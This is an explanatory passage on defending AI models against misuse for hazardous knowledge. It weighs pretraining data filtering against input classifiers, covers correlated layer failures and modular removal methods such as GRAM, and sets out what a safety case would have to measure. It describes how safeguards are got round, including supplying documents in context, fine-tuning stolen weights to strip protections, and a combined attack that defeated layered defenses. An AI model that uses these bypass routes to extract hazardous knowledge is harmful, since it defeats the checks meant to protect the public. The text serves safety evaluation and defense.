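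O'Brien now considers filtering alone insufficient for open-weight models, the subject of his post. He expects aggressive filtering to work for a time, but not to keep working as models improve. He wants developers to find ways to stop a model from reasoning about a hazardous subject in context, and considers this an unsolved scientific problem. Supplied documents are a concern for hosted models too, but those models also have guards.

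Cost is another objection to filtering. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls it "a blunt instrument" because each filtered model has one fixed set of capabilities. A developer that wanted one version for the public and another for a vetted biosecurity laboratory would have to train two models, which would be prohibitively expensive at the largest scale.

The sceptics' dilemma is weaker than it looks because it assumes a guard either works or doesn't. A guard that stops 95% of attempts on both routes works fairly well, but the filter can still reduce the 5% that get through. The dilemma holds only when *q* is at least *m*/*p*. For published science on a service with good search, the guard need only do no better with documents than without them, which is quite plausible. The dilemma holds for scattered know-how only if the guard does much worse with documents.

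### The argument that filtering still protects hosted models

O'Brien and colleagues accept that input classifiers can greatly reduce successful attacks but doubt that they can prevent all of them. If a classifier misses an attack on an unfiltered model, the attacker gets whatever knowledge the model contains, whereas someone attacking a filtered model still has to find the right documents. Anthropic argues similarly in its post on the off switch that refusal training and classifiers leave the knowledge in the model, and that controlling what knowledge the model contains would be more robust.

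Rathi and Radford also consider filtering the safer option while other safeguards remain unreliable. For hosted services, they suggest offering the public a filtered model and trusted users a full one. A developer could make the full model by teaching the filtered one the missing material instead of training from scratch. They expect this to be reasonably efficient for a developer but still quite expensive for an attacker.

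Developers' behaviour gives some support to the view that filtering is worthwhile even behind a guard. OpenAI filtered data for its hosted GPT-4o before reusing the filter for gpt-oss, and it would have had little reason to do so if it thought a guard made filtering pointless. But outsiders can't tell how much such filters achieve. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes Stella Biderman, one of the *Deep Ignorance* researchers, calling private developers "incredibly secretive".

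The filter may also be useful if someone steals the model. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a 2025 Google DeepMind paper, separates measures that limit misuse of a deployed model from measures that keep its weights secure. It explains that the first kind depends on the second, because a person with the weights can often remove safeguards by fine-tuning. A thief who runs the model privately also avoids the external guards.

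In the formula, losing the guard means that *m* and *q* both become 1. Every user of the unfiltered model then succeeds, as does a share *p* of the filtered model's users. The filter therefore prevents only a fifth of the harm when *p* = 0.8, and 59% when *p* = 0.41, as in the example of scattered know-how. The same calculation applies if an attacker disables a hosted model's guard on both routes. Filtering therefore still prevents some harm when the guard fails, but not much for published science.

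Filtering offers even less protection if the weights are stolen, because fine-tuning can restore some of the missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning could almost certainly run thousands more.

New training methods may answer the objection about cost. Anthropic and the company AE Studio tested GRAM (Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules), which adds a removable group of neurons for each hazardous subject. When the model trains on virology, for example, only the virology module learns. The developer can later delete that module from the public version and keep it in the version for vetted users. With four subjects, one training run gave 16 possible versions. Anthropic reports that deleting a module worked about as well as filtering the training data, in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The tests measured how well the models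 predicted text, not what they could help someone do. Anthropic has not used GRAM in its production models.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed a related method in *Beyond Data Filtering* and expect it to share filtering's weakness when users supply the missing knowledge. A removable module makes it cheaper to offer different models to different people, but it does not change *p* or *q*.

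### When the filter and the guard miss the same thing

Developers often describe several imperfect safeguards as layers, each catching what the others miss. Multiplying the layers' failure rates gives their combined failure rate only if the failures are independent. For example, if the filter fails to remove 5% of hazardous topics from a model's knowledge and the guard fails to recognise 5% of hazardous topics, both would miss only 0.25% of topics (0.05 × 0.05) if their failures were independent.

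The general rule is different:

P(both miss) = P(filter misses) × P(guard misses, given that the filter missed)

If the guard misses half the topics that the filter missed, the combined rate is 2.5%, ten times higher. If it misses all of them, the rate is 5%, and the guard adds no protection on the memory route.

Shared training data is one reason to expect this. Good labels are expensive, so a developer may train both classifiers on the same labelled papers. If those include few papers on some branch of a subject, or none in a certain language, both classifiers will be weak there. If one language model labels the examples for both, both will also learn its mistakes.

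A shared definition of the hazard can do as much damage, even if the training data differ. Suppose a committee lists the dangerous topics and leaves one out. The filter keeps documents on that topic, the guard lets through questions about it, and a test written from the list doesn't reveal the gap. *Deep Ignorance* has a mild form of this problem. Its filter's blocked terms and its open-book test questions both came from the WMDP collection of proxy papers. That was reasonable for an experiment on whether filtering works at all, but the test can't reveal hazards that the collection doesn't cover. O'Brien and colleagues say they did not try to settle where the boundary of acceptable knowledge should be.

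A guard may catch a dangerous passage that a filter missed, because the filter classifies documents without information about who will use them, while the guard can also use the user's question. A developer can make the two layers more independent by having separate teams define the hazard and label the data, though two teams of biologists will still share many assumptions.

Better training methods could also make the filter less dependent on its labels. Shilov and colleagues set aside a small part of a model for the unwanted subject and let labelled examples change only that part, which they delete after training. They tried to remove Spanish from a model of 64 million parameters while leaving 20% of the Spanish text unlabelled. The resulting model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on under 1% of that unlabelled text. They found that the unlabelled Spanish mostly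 changed the part they later deleted. If this works in much larger models, labelling mistakes would weaken the filter less, even if the guard made the same mistakes.

Assuming that layers fail independently is reasonable for accidents, but an attacker looks for a case in which every layer fails. In *Deep Ignorance*, filtering resisted fine-tuning and circuit breaking resisted supplied documents, but the two defenses together did not resist an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied documents. Testing each layer only against the attack it resisted would have made the combination look stronger than it was.

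### What a safety case would have to measure

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptably low. One common kind rests on inability, meaning the model can't do the harmful thing even when it tries. O'Brien and colleagues see their work as progress towards such arguments for hosted models, because a model that resists many kinds of tampering probably lacks the dangerous knowledge.

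For a filtered model with search, inability can support only half the argument. It covers what the model can do from memory, and the developer has to show separately that the guard controls what the model does with documents. At a minimum, the evidence would have to include these measurements:

| What to measure | How to test it |
|---|---|
| What the filtered model still knows | Written answers without documents, after serious attempts to draw the knowledge out |
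| The guard's miss rate without documents (*m*) | Long attacks on the unfiltered and filtered models behind the same guard |
| Whether users can find enough (*p*) | Searches by novices and experts for each kind of knowledge, with and without the service's own agent |
| The guard's miss rate with documents (*q*) | The same harmful goals with documents supplied by pasting, upload, index and live search |
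| How well each model uses documents | The same papers and practical tasks given to the filtered and unfiltered models |
| Joint failures | All layers tested together, with some hazards chosen by people who have not seen the developer's list |
| The result if the weights leak | Fine-tuning and supplied documents, separately and together |
| The cost to legitimate users | False-positive rates for working scientists, not only for all users |

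The tests should use proxy knowledge where possible, so that the safety case doesn't become a guide to the hazard. The test documents need to resemble real ones, since a test with clean abstracts might underestimate how often the guard misses a passage on page 40 of a report.

Developers also need to measure *p* and *q* on the same documents. A famous paper is easy to find, but the guard was probably trained on it or something like it. An obscure thesis is harder to find but easier for the guard to miss. Multiplying the average chance of finding a document by the average miss rate would hide this relationship, especially if users can choose which document to supply.

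Testing the layers together takes far more work than testing them separately. To show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 5%, a developer needs 59 independent trials without a failure. Testing two layers separately would take 118 trials, and multiplying the results would suggest a joint failure rate below 0.25% if the layers fail independently. Demonstrating that rate directly takes about 1,200 trials without a joint failure. Few developers could run that many, because each trial is a serious attempt by a skilled person, not a single query. It is better to claim a higher limit on the failure rate that the tests support than to rely on an assumption of independence.

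O'Brien and colleagues note that adversarial tests like theirs give only a lower bound on the worst that could happen, because even a large test can't rule out a better attack. The results also go out of date. A better search tool raises *p*, and a more capable generator gets more from each document, so a developer would have to repeat the document tests after either change, even if the filter and the guard stayed the same.
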